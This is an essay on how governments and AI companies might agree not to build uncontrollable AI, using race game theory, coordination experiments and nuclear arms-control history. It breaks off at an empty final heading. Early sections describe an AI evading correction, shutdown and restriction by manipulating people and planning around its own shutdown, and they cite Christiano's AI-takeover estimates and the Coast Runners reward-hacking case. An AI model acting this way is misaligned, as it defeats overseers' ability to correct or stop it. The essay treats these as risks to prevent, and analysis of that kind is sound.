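# Persuading States and Companies Not to Build Uncontrollable AI: What They Would Have to Agree On

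## What uncontrollable AI is and why no rival wants to stop alone

Uncontrollable AI is artificial intelligence that people can no longer correct, restrain or switch off. Many of the companies that build the most capable AI say nobody should build such a system, and some governments agree. Yet they keep making their systems more capable, largely because each expects its rivals to continue even if it stops.

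In 2022 Karl von Wendt, a German novelist who also writes about AI risk, proposed a working definition under which an AI is uncontrollable if it can get round or counter nearly all the measures people might take to correct its decisions or restrict its influence on the world. He was writing for politicians and for scientists in other fields. A companion post, *Let's talk about uncontrollable AI*, explains that people outside the small circle who study existential risk from AI tend to be deeply sceptical about it.

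Von Wendt calls an AI uncontrollable if it reliably wins the "game of dominance". In this game, the AI plans a series of actions to move the world from its current state to a target state. People who dislike the target try to stop the AI by overruling a decision, blocking an action or cutting the power. The AI wins if it reaches its target anyway.

An AI can win a game without being good at everything. AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in four games out of five, could only play Go. The game of dominance is far more complicated than Go, but there too some skills matter more than others. Fast decisions, a large memory and skill at manipulating people would help a great deal, while handling tools or moving around a room might hardly matter. Von Wendt adds that the AI would need what the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, meaning that its model of the world includes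 the AI itself as something its plan depends on. This does not require consciousness. A planner that represents itself in this way can work out that a shutdown or a change to its goal would spoil the plan.

The definition is awkward to apply because it describes an ability that a system could have for years without any occasion to use. Whether a system has that ability also depends on who is supervising it. A model that can evade one tired supervisor may fail against a company that monitors everything it does, so the same software might meet the definition at one company but not at another.

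### Control and alignment

Alignment means making an AI's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Control means being able to step in when they do not match. An AI can easily be misaligned but still controllable. For example, researchers once trained an AI to play the boat-racing game *Coast Runners* for points, and it learned to steer in endless circles collecting bonuses instead of finishing the course. This was far from what the game's designers intended, but anyone could have turned the AI off.

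An AI could also be aligned but uncontrollable, doing exactly what its makers wanted at launch, with nobody able to change it afterwards. Human values shift over time (for much of history, most people found slavery acceptable), so an AI that held the world to the values its makers had at launch would suit people less well every decade. Its makers might also discover too late that they had left something out of its goal.

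A powerful AI can be dangerous even if its makers control it. Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger of superintelligence (AI much more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks) is the power it would confer, whether or not its makers kept control of it. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the few people in charge of an obedient superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, which would make a coup far more likely. An agreement not to build uncontrollable AI would not address this danger.

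### Who is racing, and how near the danger might be

The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose chief executive, Eddie Wu, has announced a plan, backed by more than 53 billion dollars, to reach superintelligence. The American and Chinese governments can fund these companies, restrict them or speed them up. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited Wu's plan when it argued that an American pause would "hand an enormous advantage to China". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats this argument as the standard objection to any moratorium.

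The American companies reason similarly about one another. When their leaders called for a slower pace in September 2026, none of them wanted to slow down without some assurance that the others would not take advantage, Connor Martin observed in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. Investors also gave them reason not to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell the week of the leaders' call.

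Much of the urgency comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, so that each generation would speed up the next. The mathematician I. J. Good described this in 1965 and called the result an "intelligence explosion". This prospect makes a race more dangerous but also more tempting, because a lead of a few months might grow until nobody could close it. Katzke and Futerman point out that control methods that work on one generation may fail on the next, and that very fast progress would leave hardly any time to find new ones.

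Paul Christiano helped invent the technique of training AI on human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In lectures in November 2026, he said there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years (Christiano and Wiblin, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, 2026). By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, and a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He would put the odds at roughly 50% if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, but he expects them to take more care and stresses that any such number is subjective. In September he had put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de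 un riesgo alto* (2026).

The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton has put the risk of AI escaping control and wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%. Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chip company Nvidia, dismissed a 10% figure from Hinton as "not grounded on science", according to Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026). Years earlier, the AI researcher Andrew Ng had compared such fears to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

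### A worked game

These disagreements also matter in practice, because a developer's estimate of the risk changes what it should do about its rivals. A small game with hypothetical numbers shows how.

Two developers each choose whether to build a very powerful AI or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6. If only one builds, the builder gets 10 and the other gets 2. If both build, each has an even chance of coming first, so each expects 6. But if either or both build, there is a probability *p* of a disaster, in which case both get −30 instead.

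If a developer is sure its rival will hold back, building alone gives it 10 with probability 1 − *p* and −30 with probability *p*, for an average of 10 − 40*p*. Holding back gives it 6, so building is better for it only if *p* is below 10%.

| Chance of disaster | Both hold back | Lone builder | Rival of a lone builder | Both build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| 5% | 6 | 8 | 0.4 | 4.2 |
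| 20% | 6 | 2 | −4.4 | −1.2 |

At 5% the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and the mathematician Albert Tucker later added the name and the story of two suspects whom the police question separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, so both betray and end up worse off than if both had kept quiet. Developers face the same choice. A developer that builds gets 8 rather than 6 if its rival holds back, and 4.2 rather than 0.4 if its rival builds. So both build and get 4.2 each, though they would have got 6 each if both had held back.

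At 20%, the table describes an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma. Building against a restrained rival now earns 2 instead of 6, so neither developer wants to build if the other will hold back. But if the rival builds anyway, holding back gives −4.4 and building gives −1.2, because the disaster risk is already there and restraint only gives up the chance of winning. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, since neither developer gains by changing course alone.

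Which of the two outcomes they reach depends on how much each trusts the other to hold back. If the rival holds back with probability *q*, holding back yields 6*q* − 4.4(1 − *q*) on average and building yields 2*q* − 1.2(1 − *q*). Holding back is better once *q* passes about 44%. More generally, if the chance of disaster is *p*, *q* must exceed (1 − *p*)/(9*p*), which is 81% when *p* is 12% and 11% when *p* is 50%.

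Christiano's two September estimates fall on either side of the 10% threshold. They are odds for the world over one year and over three, which is not quite what *p* stands for, but they show that a small difference in *p* can change the game. A developer that put *p* at 4% should build regardless of what its rival did, while one that put it at 15% should hold back if it were at least 63% confident that its rival would too.

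Compared with mutual restraint, winning alone adds 4 and disaster takes away 36, nine times as much, which puts the line at 10%. A philosophy teacher's forum post, *The AI race is not a prisoner’s dilemma*, works out the general rule. The line is at 50% if disaster is only as bad as winning is good, and drops to 1% if disaster is ninety-nine times as bad. The teacher was answering the writer Hunter Ash, who argues that AI is unlike nuclear weapons because a country can own a bomb and never fire it, but making an uncontrollable AI and "firing" it are the same act. A country that holds back therefore has nothing to retaliate with, and Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". The teacher replies that how badly the loser fares doesn't affect where the line falls. This is true in the worked game, where the comparison is between 10 − 40*p* and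 6 and doesn't include the loser's 2.

Ash's fear does matter, though. If losing the race meant −10 instead of 2, the game would still be an assurance game at a 20% risk, but each side would need to be 67% sure that the other would stop, up from 44%. A developer that expected recursive self-improvement to make a small lead permanent might also value winning at 20 rather than 10, and would then do better by building alone at any risk below 28%.

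More elaborate models depend on the same comparison. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), two countries choose between careful and hurried development. Coming first is worth *A* and coming second *B*, a careful country has a chance *x* of beating a hurried one, and if either country hurries, each loses *c*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*) is greater than *c*. If it is smaller, the race is a coordination game with the same two stable outcomes as the assurance game. For example, if a careful country still wins 30% of the time and first place is worth 8 more than second, a shared loss above 1.6 is enough to make joint restraint stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding existential risk to the race could create conditions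 for cooperation.

Katzke and Futerman go further and argue that a race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. They reason that losing control of a technology strong enough to overwhelm any army would be ruinous, so the power that gives states a reason to race also gives them a reason not to. But in one of their own examples, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its superintelligence and a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it still builds.

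Which game the rivals are playing depends on how controllable they think the AI would be, and how it ends depends on what each expects the other to do. Anyone who wants them to stop may have to change both beliefs. If they put the risk below the line, reassurance is useless or worse, since a sincere promise from one side to hold back gives the other a reason to build. If they put it above the line, fear of the AI is not enough to stop them, because each must also expect the other to hold back. Two developers that both put the risk at 20%, but give each other only a 40% chance of holding back, will both build, an outcome each rates at −1.2.

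### What the game leaves out

The game assumes that both developers agree about *p*, but real developers don't. If one puts the risk at 5% and the other at 20%, the first builds whatever the other does. The second would much rather that both held back, but it expects the first to build, so it builds too. Even two developers that privately fear disaster may race if each suspects the other is an optimist. This is why von Wendt and others place their hopes in common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

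More players make trust harder. Suppose a developer has eight rivals, each with an independent 90% chance of holding back, and a single builder is enough to make everyone else's restraint useless. The chance that all eight hold back is only 43%, just short of what the game requires at a 20% risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds a similar effect in a model of competing firms. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed, and beyond a critical number of firms, they race even though they expect reaching the goal to leave them worse off.

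Rivals are also unevenly matched. Roussel and colleagues describe a situation they call "Subversion", in which the leader is frightened enough to pause but the laggard sees the pause as its only chance to overtake. In that situation, the leader makes things worse by pausing.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. The firms race when risk is low, may either race or hold back when it is middling, and never race all-out when it is high. That last result is more hopeful than the worked game, in which a firm always does better by racing if its rival races, because here a firm can pause and count on its rival's own wish to survive. There is less reason for hope when firms hide their best models until release, since a long delay lets a cheat build up a big lead before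 anyone can respond. Holding back a powerful model that already exists is also risky. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, recounts Christiano's worry that if a company delayed a release for safety's sake, the model might leak or be stolen.

In the game, both players also know what counts as building uncontrollable AI. Real developers release one somewhat stronger model after another, and they have no shared test for identifying the one that nobody should make.

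## The 2023 proposal to coordinate through common knowledge, and experiments that test it

In 2023 von Wendt proposed ending the AI race by starting with common knowledge rather than treaties or inspectors. If enough people understood that an uncontrollable AI would probably destroy everyone's future, and each knew that the others understood it too, they might choose not to build one.

His argument rests on three premises. Giving a superintelligent AI human values is very hard and may be impossible. At the current pace, developers will probably be able to build an uncontrollable AI before anyone has solved that problem. And an uncontrollable AI with the wrong goals would very likely ruin humanity's future. If all three are true, the only safe course is not to build such an AI, at least until someone has solved alignment.

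The usual objection is that this would take an impossible degree of cooperation. When many people can each take a dangerous step alone, the one who most underestimates the danger will take it and expose everyone else to the consequences, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. Critics conclude that no regulation could bind every laboratory, so someone will eventually build uncontrollable AI.

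Von Wendt replies that people coordinate all the time with very little enforcement. Drivers stop at red lights partly to avoid a police fine, but mostly because they trust each other to follow the same lights. A hundred-dollar note has value only because people believe others will accept it. People also share a sense of what not to do, such as climbing into a cage to stroke a tiger. He also cites historical cases, including the end of legal slavery in most of the world, restraint in genetic experiments on human embryos, nuclear deterrence and the ban on biological weapons. Regulation played a part in several of these, but he thinks a common understanding that the thing was wrong came first.

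Von Wendt wants people to establish first that they can prevent uncontrollable AI. A developer who thinks that someone will build it anyway has no reason to hold back and may prefer to get there first. If every developer believes this, the belief becomes self-fulfilling. Von Wendt calls the wish to get there first a fallacy, because it doesn't matter who builds the AI that destroys the world. This argument should persuade a developer who expects the AI to escape anyone's control, but it will not persuade one who trusts its own safety work and distrusts its rival's.

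Von Wendt offers two counterexamples himself. During the covid pandemic, common knowledge never became strong enough to get everyone vaccinated and wearing masks. Plenty of people know about climate change and know that others know, yet many companies and governments act as if it weren't happening. Covid deniers had their own false common knowledge, which better information might have corrected, whereas a country can accept all the climate science and still prefer that others pay for cutting emissions.

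Roads still work if a few drivers run red lights, but von Wendt's plan requires that nobody be both willing and able to build an uncontrollable AI. He therefore concedes that common knowledge needs help from regulation. Persuasion would reduce the number of people who want to build such an AI, while tracking advanced chips and restricting access to computing power would reduce the number who can.

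If, for example, twenty groups can build an uncontrollable AI and each has an independent 1% chance of trying, the chance that at least one tries is 18%. Cutting the number of able groups to five lowers this to 5%, as does persuading all twenty until each has only a 0.25% chance of trying.

Finally, von Wendt calls for research into what exactly makes an AI uncontrollable, so that people can draw red lines. Everyone who could cross them would have to know the research and know that the others knew it. Drivers in his traffic example can rely on one another at a junction because they can all see the colour of the light, but AI developers have no such signal.

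### Why many confirmations can fall short

People have common knowledge of a fact when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If the chain stops after some number of levels, they have only shared knowledge.

*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) illustrates the difference with two hikers, Agnes and Bertram, who climb a mountain by separate paths. They have agreed to camp at the top, or to sleep in a hut at the base if the weather turns bad. Each carries half of the camping gear, so the worst outcome is to end up in different places. Both see a thunderstorm coming, but neither knows whether the other has seen it. Bertram sends Agnes a text message and she confirms that she got it. Now each knows that the other knows. But Agnes can't tell whether her confirmation arrived. If it didn't, Bertram may think she missed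 his warning and go to the top so that she isn't alone there. She could ask him to confirm that he got it, but then he would have the same worry about his reply.

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that the doubt remaining after a few messages can matter a great deal, however small it seems. The game can be retold with the hikers and some made-up numbers. Only Bertram can see the weather, and storms are rare. If there is a storm, his phone automatically messages Agnes's, and the phones then automatically confirm each other's messages until one gets lost. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost. In a storm, meeting at the base is worth 1 to each hiker, going to the top is worth 0, and going down alone is worth −2. In good weather, both prefer the top.

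If Agnes receives nothing, there is probably no storm, so she goes up. Suppose Bertram's phone has sent its first message and received no reply. Either his message got lost or her reply did. His message is slightly more likely to have got lost, at 50.25%, because her reply could get lost only if his message had arrived. If his message got lost, Agnes has heard nothing and is going up. Bertram can then expect at best 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2, or about −0.51, from going down, so he does better by going up as well.

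Agnes faces the same odds if she has received his first message but no answer to her reply. Her reply probably got lost, in which case Bertram is going up, so she goes up too. The same reasoning applies after every later message, so both hikers climb into the storm however many messages get through.

This depends on the payoffs. Each hiker always gives the other just under a 50% chance of having received one more message. That would be enough if going down alone were less bad than meeting at the base is good. In the worked game, a developer that puts the risk of disaster at 20% needs 44% confidence in its rival, so it could hold back after a few messages. A developer that puts the risk at 15% needs 63%, which it could not reach through any number of messages.

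People can coordinate with slightly less than perfect common knowledge. According to formal work summarised in *Beyond unison*, a paper on group music-making, people can behave almost as if something were common knowledge when everyone is 99% sure of it, 99% sure that everyone else is, and so on without end. But a finite string of confirmations does not produce even this weaker form of common knowledge.

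An event that people witness openly and together does create common knowledge. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, stress that it must also be obvious that the event is public. If the residents of an apartment block all peep through their curtains at a vandal in the courtyard, they all know about the vandal, but none knows that the others do. *Faulty Communication*, which extends Rubinstein's game to more than two players, finds that coordination can still fail if the players meet publicly but never all at once. Separate talks, each with a few companies or governments, could fail for the same reason.

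### How people respond to public and private news

Few people reason like Rubinstein's players, but many respond to whether information is public. Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker tested this in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge* (2014). The paper covers four experiments on 1,033 people, according to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*.

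Participants played butchers and bakers in a market. A baker could make dinner rolls for a small but certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger one. The buns were profitable only if the butcher made hot dogs, which the butcher would do only if the price was good. In one version, a messenger told the baker that the price was good, but the baker did not know whether the butcher had heard. In another, the baker also learned that the butcher knew the price. In a third, the baker learned in addition that the butcher knew that the baker knew. In the last version, a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone.

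In Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015), Thomas said that about 15% of people tried to cooperate when they had only private knowledge, about 50% when they had shared knowledge and about 85% when they had common knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* reports similar figures from a 2016 talk by Pinker. He gave about 10%, just under half and about 90%, with the middle figure covering both kinds of shared knowledge. Cooperation therefore rose by roughly 40 percentage points when people learned that their partner also knew the price, and by about as much again when the loudspeaker announced it.

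This is good evidence for von Wendt's claim that common knowledge helps people coordinate, but the market is an assurance game. A baker who expects the butcher to make hot dogs earns most by making buns. Von Wendt relied on a review of such experiments, *Common knowledge, coordination, and strategic mentalizing in human social life* (De Freitas, Thomas and colleagues, 2019), which distinguishes coordination, in which everyone involved gains, from altruism, in which one person gives something up to help another. A developer that puts the risk of disaster at 5% is in neither position. It does better by racing whatever its rival does, so being more certain that the rival will hold back gives it no reason to do the same. If a loudspeaker announced to all developers that the risk was 5%, each would learn that the others had good reason to race.

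People also think they have common knowledge when they don't. Bolander and colleagues tested this on 802 people with a game about two coworkers who take different buses to work. They arrive ten minutes apart, between 8:10 and 9:10, and each knows only their own arrival time. They want to meet in the canteen for coffee, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go straight to the office. Each player starts with a bonus, and the game deducts a small penalty if both choose the same place and a very large one if they choose differently.

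A player who arrives at 8:50 has to worry that the colleague might arrive at 9:00. A player who arrives at 8:40 has time for coffee, but the colleague might have arrived at 8:50 and be worrying that the player will arrive at 9:00. The same doubt extends to arrivals at 8:30, 8:20 and 8:10. The only plan that never fails is for both players to go to the office every day, which would have left each of them with $9.80 of a $10 bonus.

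Hardly anyone followed the safe plan. The 680 participants, recruited online, kept $2.36 on average, and only 46 of the 340 pairs finished ten rounds with any money left. When one player arrived at 8:50, almost half of pairs ended up in different places. Players who lost heavily became a little less confident but still did not adopt the safe plan. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether someone who arrived at 8:10 and their colleague would have common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00. Of the participants, 89% said yes, though some may have understood the term loosely. Fewer than 4% recognised that the two could not have agreed on any safe time for going to the canteen.

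De Freitas and colleagues found a milder version of the same mistake in 2026. They showed 57 people cartoons in which two security guards notice spilled coffee, then asked about a sentence of the form "Sally knows that I'm aware that she realises", extended to eighteen levels. When the guards had watched the spill in full view of each other, 89.5% of viewers correctly agreed that such a chain would hold however long it became. But when each guard had watched from behind a bookshelf, unaware of the other, 17.5% still agreed.

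Leaders of rival AI companies could make this mistake too. If each has privately told a few of the others that the race is frightening, they may all assume a shared understanding that would fail the first time someone relied on it. A joint public statement would be closer to the loudspeaker. But only the fact that they had signed it would become common knowledge, and each leader would still have to guess whether the others meant to act on it.

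### Finding the edge of the cliff

Even if it were common knowledge that a disaster lay ahead, people might still fail to avoid it if they didn't know where it began. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg tested this with groups of students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany. The researchers had climate change in mind, but the instructions mentioned only poker chips and a "joint project".

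*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports experiments in which each of the ten players in a group could give up to twenty chips. Ten of a player's chips cost 10 cents each and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip given paid 5 cents to each member of the group, but if the group's total fell short of a threshold, everyone lost €15. With a threshold of 150, a group whose members gave fifteen chips each would finish with €12.50 per person, on top of a €20 participation fee. If nobody gave anything, each would finish €4 down. Before deciding, players proposed a group target and pledged an individual contribution, and everyone knew that neither was binding.

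The 2012 paper reports an experiment with 400 students, in which ten groups played each version of the game. When players knew that the threshold was 150, eight of the ten groups reached it. The other two fell short because one player in each gave far less than promised. When players knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, all ten groups reached the threshold. But when a computerised spinning wheel was going to choose a threshold between 100 and 200, all ten failed. Nine gave too little to have any chance of success, and the tenth had a 7% chance.

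Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then tried narrower ranges, all centred on 150. The table combines the new results with two sets from the earlier experiment.

| Threshold | Groups that averted the loss | Average total given | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 151 | 98% |
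| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had a 30–80% chance | 154 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | None | 117 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 113 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None | 77 | 18% |

Cooperation breaks down abruptly as the range widens, somewhere between ten chips and twenty, because giving another chip stops being worth the cost to a selfish player. Suppose the other players have already given enough to bring the total inside the range. One more expensive chip costs a player 95 cents, since 5 cents of the euro come back. If the range is ten chips wide, that chip cuts the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which is worth €1.50, more than the chip costs. If the range is twenty chips wide, the chip cuts the chance by only 5 percentage points, which is worth 75 cents, so a selfish player keeps the money.

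Aiming for the safe total is stable only if the range is at most *X*/(*c* − *b*) chips wide, where *X* is the loss, *c* is the price of an expensive chip and *b* is the amount each chip returns to the player who gives it. Here that is 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips. The players are in an assurance game if the range is narrower than this and a prisoner's dilemma if it is wider, although the disaster is equally bad in both.

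Pledges did not predict the collapse. The average pledge rose slightly as the range widened, from 14.7 chips when the threshold was certain to 15.8 in the widest range, while the average contribution fell from 15.1 to 7.7. In a questionnaire after the game, players facing the wider ranges said they had used their announcements mainly to get others to give. A company's promise to stop before its AI becomes dangerous may be just as unreliable if nobody knows where the danger starts.

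These were students playing once for small sums, so the results cannot show how governments or companies would behave. But the same logic applies to AI, and it exposes a gap in von Wendt's plan. The players failed because nobody could tell which chip would make the difference. Ignorance of the danger can hardly have been the cause, since they had all read the same instructions, answered test questions and played five practice rounds. AI developers have a similar problem telling which somewhat stronger model would be too dangerous, which supports von Wendt's call for research to show where to draw the red lines.

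Coordinating on AI is harder in some ways. Students could make up for one who gave too little by giving more themselves, but eight companies that hold back cannot make up for a ninth that builds. The students also knew that there was a threshold and that every value in the range was equally likely, while AI experts disagree about whether there is a threshold and how far away it is. Uncertainty about the size of the loss did no harm in the experiment, but that is little reassurance about AI, because even the smallest loss the students faced, €10, was well worth avoiding. Estimates of the danger from AI vary so much that racing looks sensible under some of them. AI may be easier in one respect, because companies can watch one another for years and change course, while the students chose their contributions once, without seeing what the others gave.

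Negotiators might try to avoid the uncertainty by choosing a line well short of where they think the danger begins. Climate negotiators did something like this in the Copenhagen Accord of 2009, which set a limit of 2 °C of warming. But the cuts countries then pledged were almost certain to be too small to meet it. Crossing an agreed line does not itself cause disaster if the real threshold is somewhere else, so each country can still gain by leaving the effort to others.

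Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when fear of crossing the threshold is too weak to hold countries back, a treaty has to include a penalty. Their example is the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which restricts trade with countries that don't join. If losing that trade costs a country more than it saves by staying out, it will want to join as long as it expects others to. A red line for AI would need a comparable penalty for crossing it.

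### Knowing the danger and knowing who is ahead

Von Wendt wants developers to know more about the danger and about one another, but there is reason to be careful about what they learn. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, and finds that the danger tends to increase as the teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities.

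Each team gets a random capability between 0 and some maximum, *μ*, then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI turns out well with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 1, it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

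For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, the formulas give a disaster risk of zero if neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. The risk is 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and 42% if both teams know both capabilities.

A team that knows nothing about either side's capabilities has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety would improve its odds a little but would also endanger a victory it might well have won anyway, so it takes full precautions. Once teams know their own capabilities, a weak one has a reason to cut corners, since it is unlikely to win otherwise. If two teams know they are almost level, the leader drops its precautions to keep the other from overtaking it.

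Openness can also lower the risk. If enmity and the maximum capability are both 0.5, so that skill matters little compared with risk-taking, the risk is 78% when each team knows only its own capability and 67% when both teams know both capabilities. The risk is still lowest, at 50%, when neither team knows either capability. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust teams would need to reach an agreement. The model does not include agreements or allow a team to decide not to build.

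Every team in the model also knows exactly how much more likely a disaster becomes when it cuts its precautions. Only what the teams know about capabilities varies. The result is therefore a reason for caution about telling rivals who is ahead, but not about spreading knowledge of the hazard, which is what von Wendt mainly wants.

In practice, it is hard to share evidence of AI's dangers or of a company's restraint without also revealing how advanced the company's AI is. The most convincing evidence that AI can escape human control would be a real model that did so in a test, but publishing the test would also show rivals how capable the model was. A company that opened its laboratories to prove that it was holding back might reveal how close it had come to the limit. It could reveal less by admitting an inspector who told its rivals only whether it had stayed below the limit, though the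 inspector would need to know what to measure.

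## Nuclear weapons: controlling material that can be counted

Nuclear inspectors know what to measure, because an atomic bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce and can be weighed. This is one reason people who want rules for AI often turn to nuclear history. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, frequently mentions the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, tells employees to read a history of the atomic bomb, according to Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*. A closer parallel to uncontrollable AI is that some of the bomb's builders briefly feared a single explosion might destroy the world, themselves included.

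### Could a bomb ignite the air?

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist working on the American bomb, asked whether an explosion could get hot enough to fuse the nitrogen that makes up most of the air. The energy released might then heat the surrounding air enough to keep the reaction spreading until the whole atmosphere burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who later led the Los Alamos laboratory, went to Michigan to discuss the danger with Arthur Compton, a senior figure in the project. Their colleague Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's figures. He later said he "didn't believe it from the first minute", according to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*.

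Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the case against ignition in a report dated August 1946. The fire could spread only if burning air gained energy from fusion faster than it lost energy, so they compared the two rates. Electrons in a very hot gas give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei, and most of that radiation escapes because air is transparent to it.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. For example, they assumed that the nuclei reacted practically every time they touched, and that every reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts, the energy released when two nitrogen nuclei fuse and emit a helium nucleus.

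Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature. The margin shrank as the air got hotter, to a factor of 1.6 at roughly 100 billion degrees. But a bomb would have to heat a ball of air 57 metres in radius to about that temperature, because particles would escape from a smaller one before they passed on much of their energy. Even if all the energy went into the air, this would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of bomb material, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. In a large fireball, hot electrons would also lose energy to the light passing through it, which would make a chain reaction in air "impossible", according to the report's summary, quoted in Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*.

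The calculation could settle the question because physicists everywhere shared the theory behind it. A Soviet physicist who distrusted Teller could repeat it. Nobody had to guess where the danger began, as Barrett and Dannenberg's students did, because the energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. Bethe (1946) discussed the fear publicly in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that March, although the full report stayed secret until 1973. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would require twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as they contain, and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons.

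Teller wrote in October 1945 that the risk of igniting the atmosphere had been greater at the time of the first bomb test that July, because the scientists' conclusions had rested on longer extrapolations. The 1946 report still called for further work, since its argument was complex and had little experimental support. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites three in a million as the highest chance of ignition that Compton would accept. Christiano's September estimate of a 4% chance of catastrophic loss of control of AI within a year is about 13,000 times as high, and AI researchers have no equation that would show whether it is too high or too low.

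### Who should own the uranium?

Governments could still use the bomb on each other, even though it would not burn the atmosphere. In March 1946 the US State Department published a plan to prevent this, the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, as a basis for discussion rather than as official policy. It is better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Dean Acheson, who chaired the committee behind it, and David Lilienthal, who led the committee's advisers, including Oppenheimer.

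The advisers doubted that inspectors could police national atomic programmes. They classed three kinds of activity as dangerous: mining and processing uranium and thorium, running plants that could produce bomb material, and research on atomic explosives. A new international body, the Atomic Development Authority, would take charge of all three and would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium. Countries could still do other research and run safer power reactors under licence. The advisers rejected a total monopoly because it would disrupt so much of industry that governments might never accept it.

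International ownership would also make cheating easier to recognise. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any national mine would be a violation, whatever its owner intended. Inspectors would not have to work out what the ore was for, as they would if countries could mine uranium for peaceful purposes.

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised American plan to the United Nations. He added swift punishment for violators and insisted that no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban and destroy atomic weapons, then arrange the controls, and keep the veto. At the end of the year the UN's atomic energy commission backed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland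 abstaining. The plan failed without Soviet consent, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

Each government wanted the other to take the first big risk. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to open its mines and give up its bomb project while the Americans kept their weapons. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans had to disarm in return for a promise that nobody could yet check. According to Milestone Documents' *J. Robert Oppenheimer*, US Secretary of State James Byrnes thought it foolish to give up such a military advantage and did not trust Moscow. The Acheson–Lilienthal advisers had recognized that the order of steps would matter and expected the new body's charter to set it.

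The talks failed even though both governments knew what a bomb was and which materials it required. A shared definition of uncontrollable AI would therefore not be enough for an agreement. The United States and China would still have to decide who stops first, and whichever country was ahead would give up more.

### Counting in kilograms

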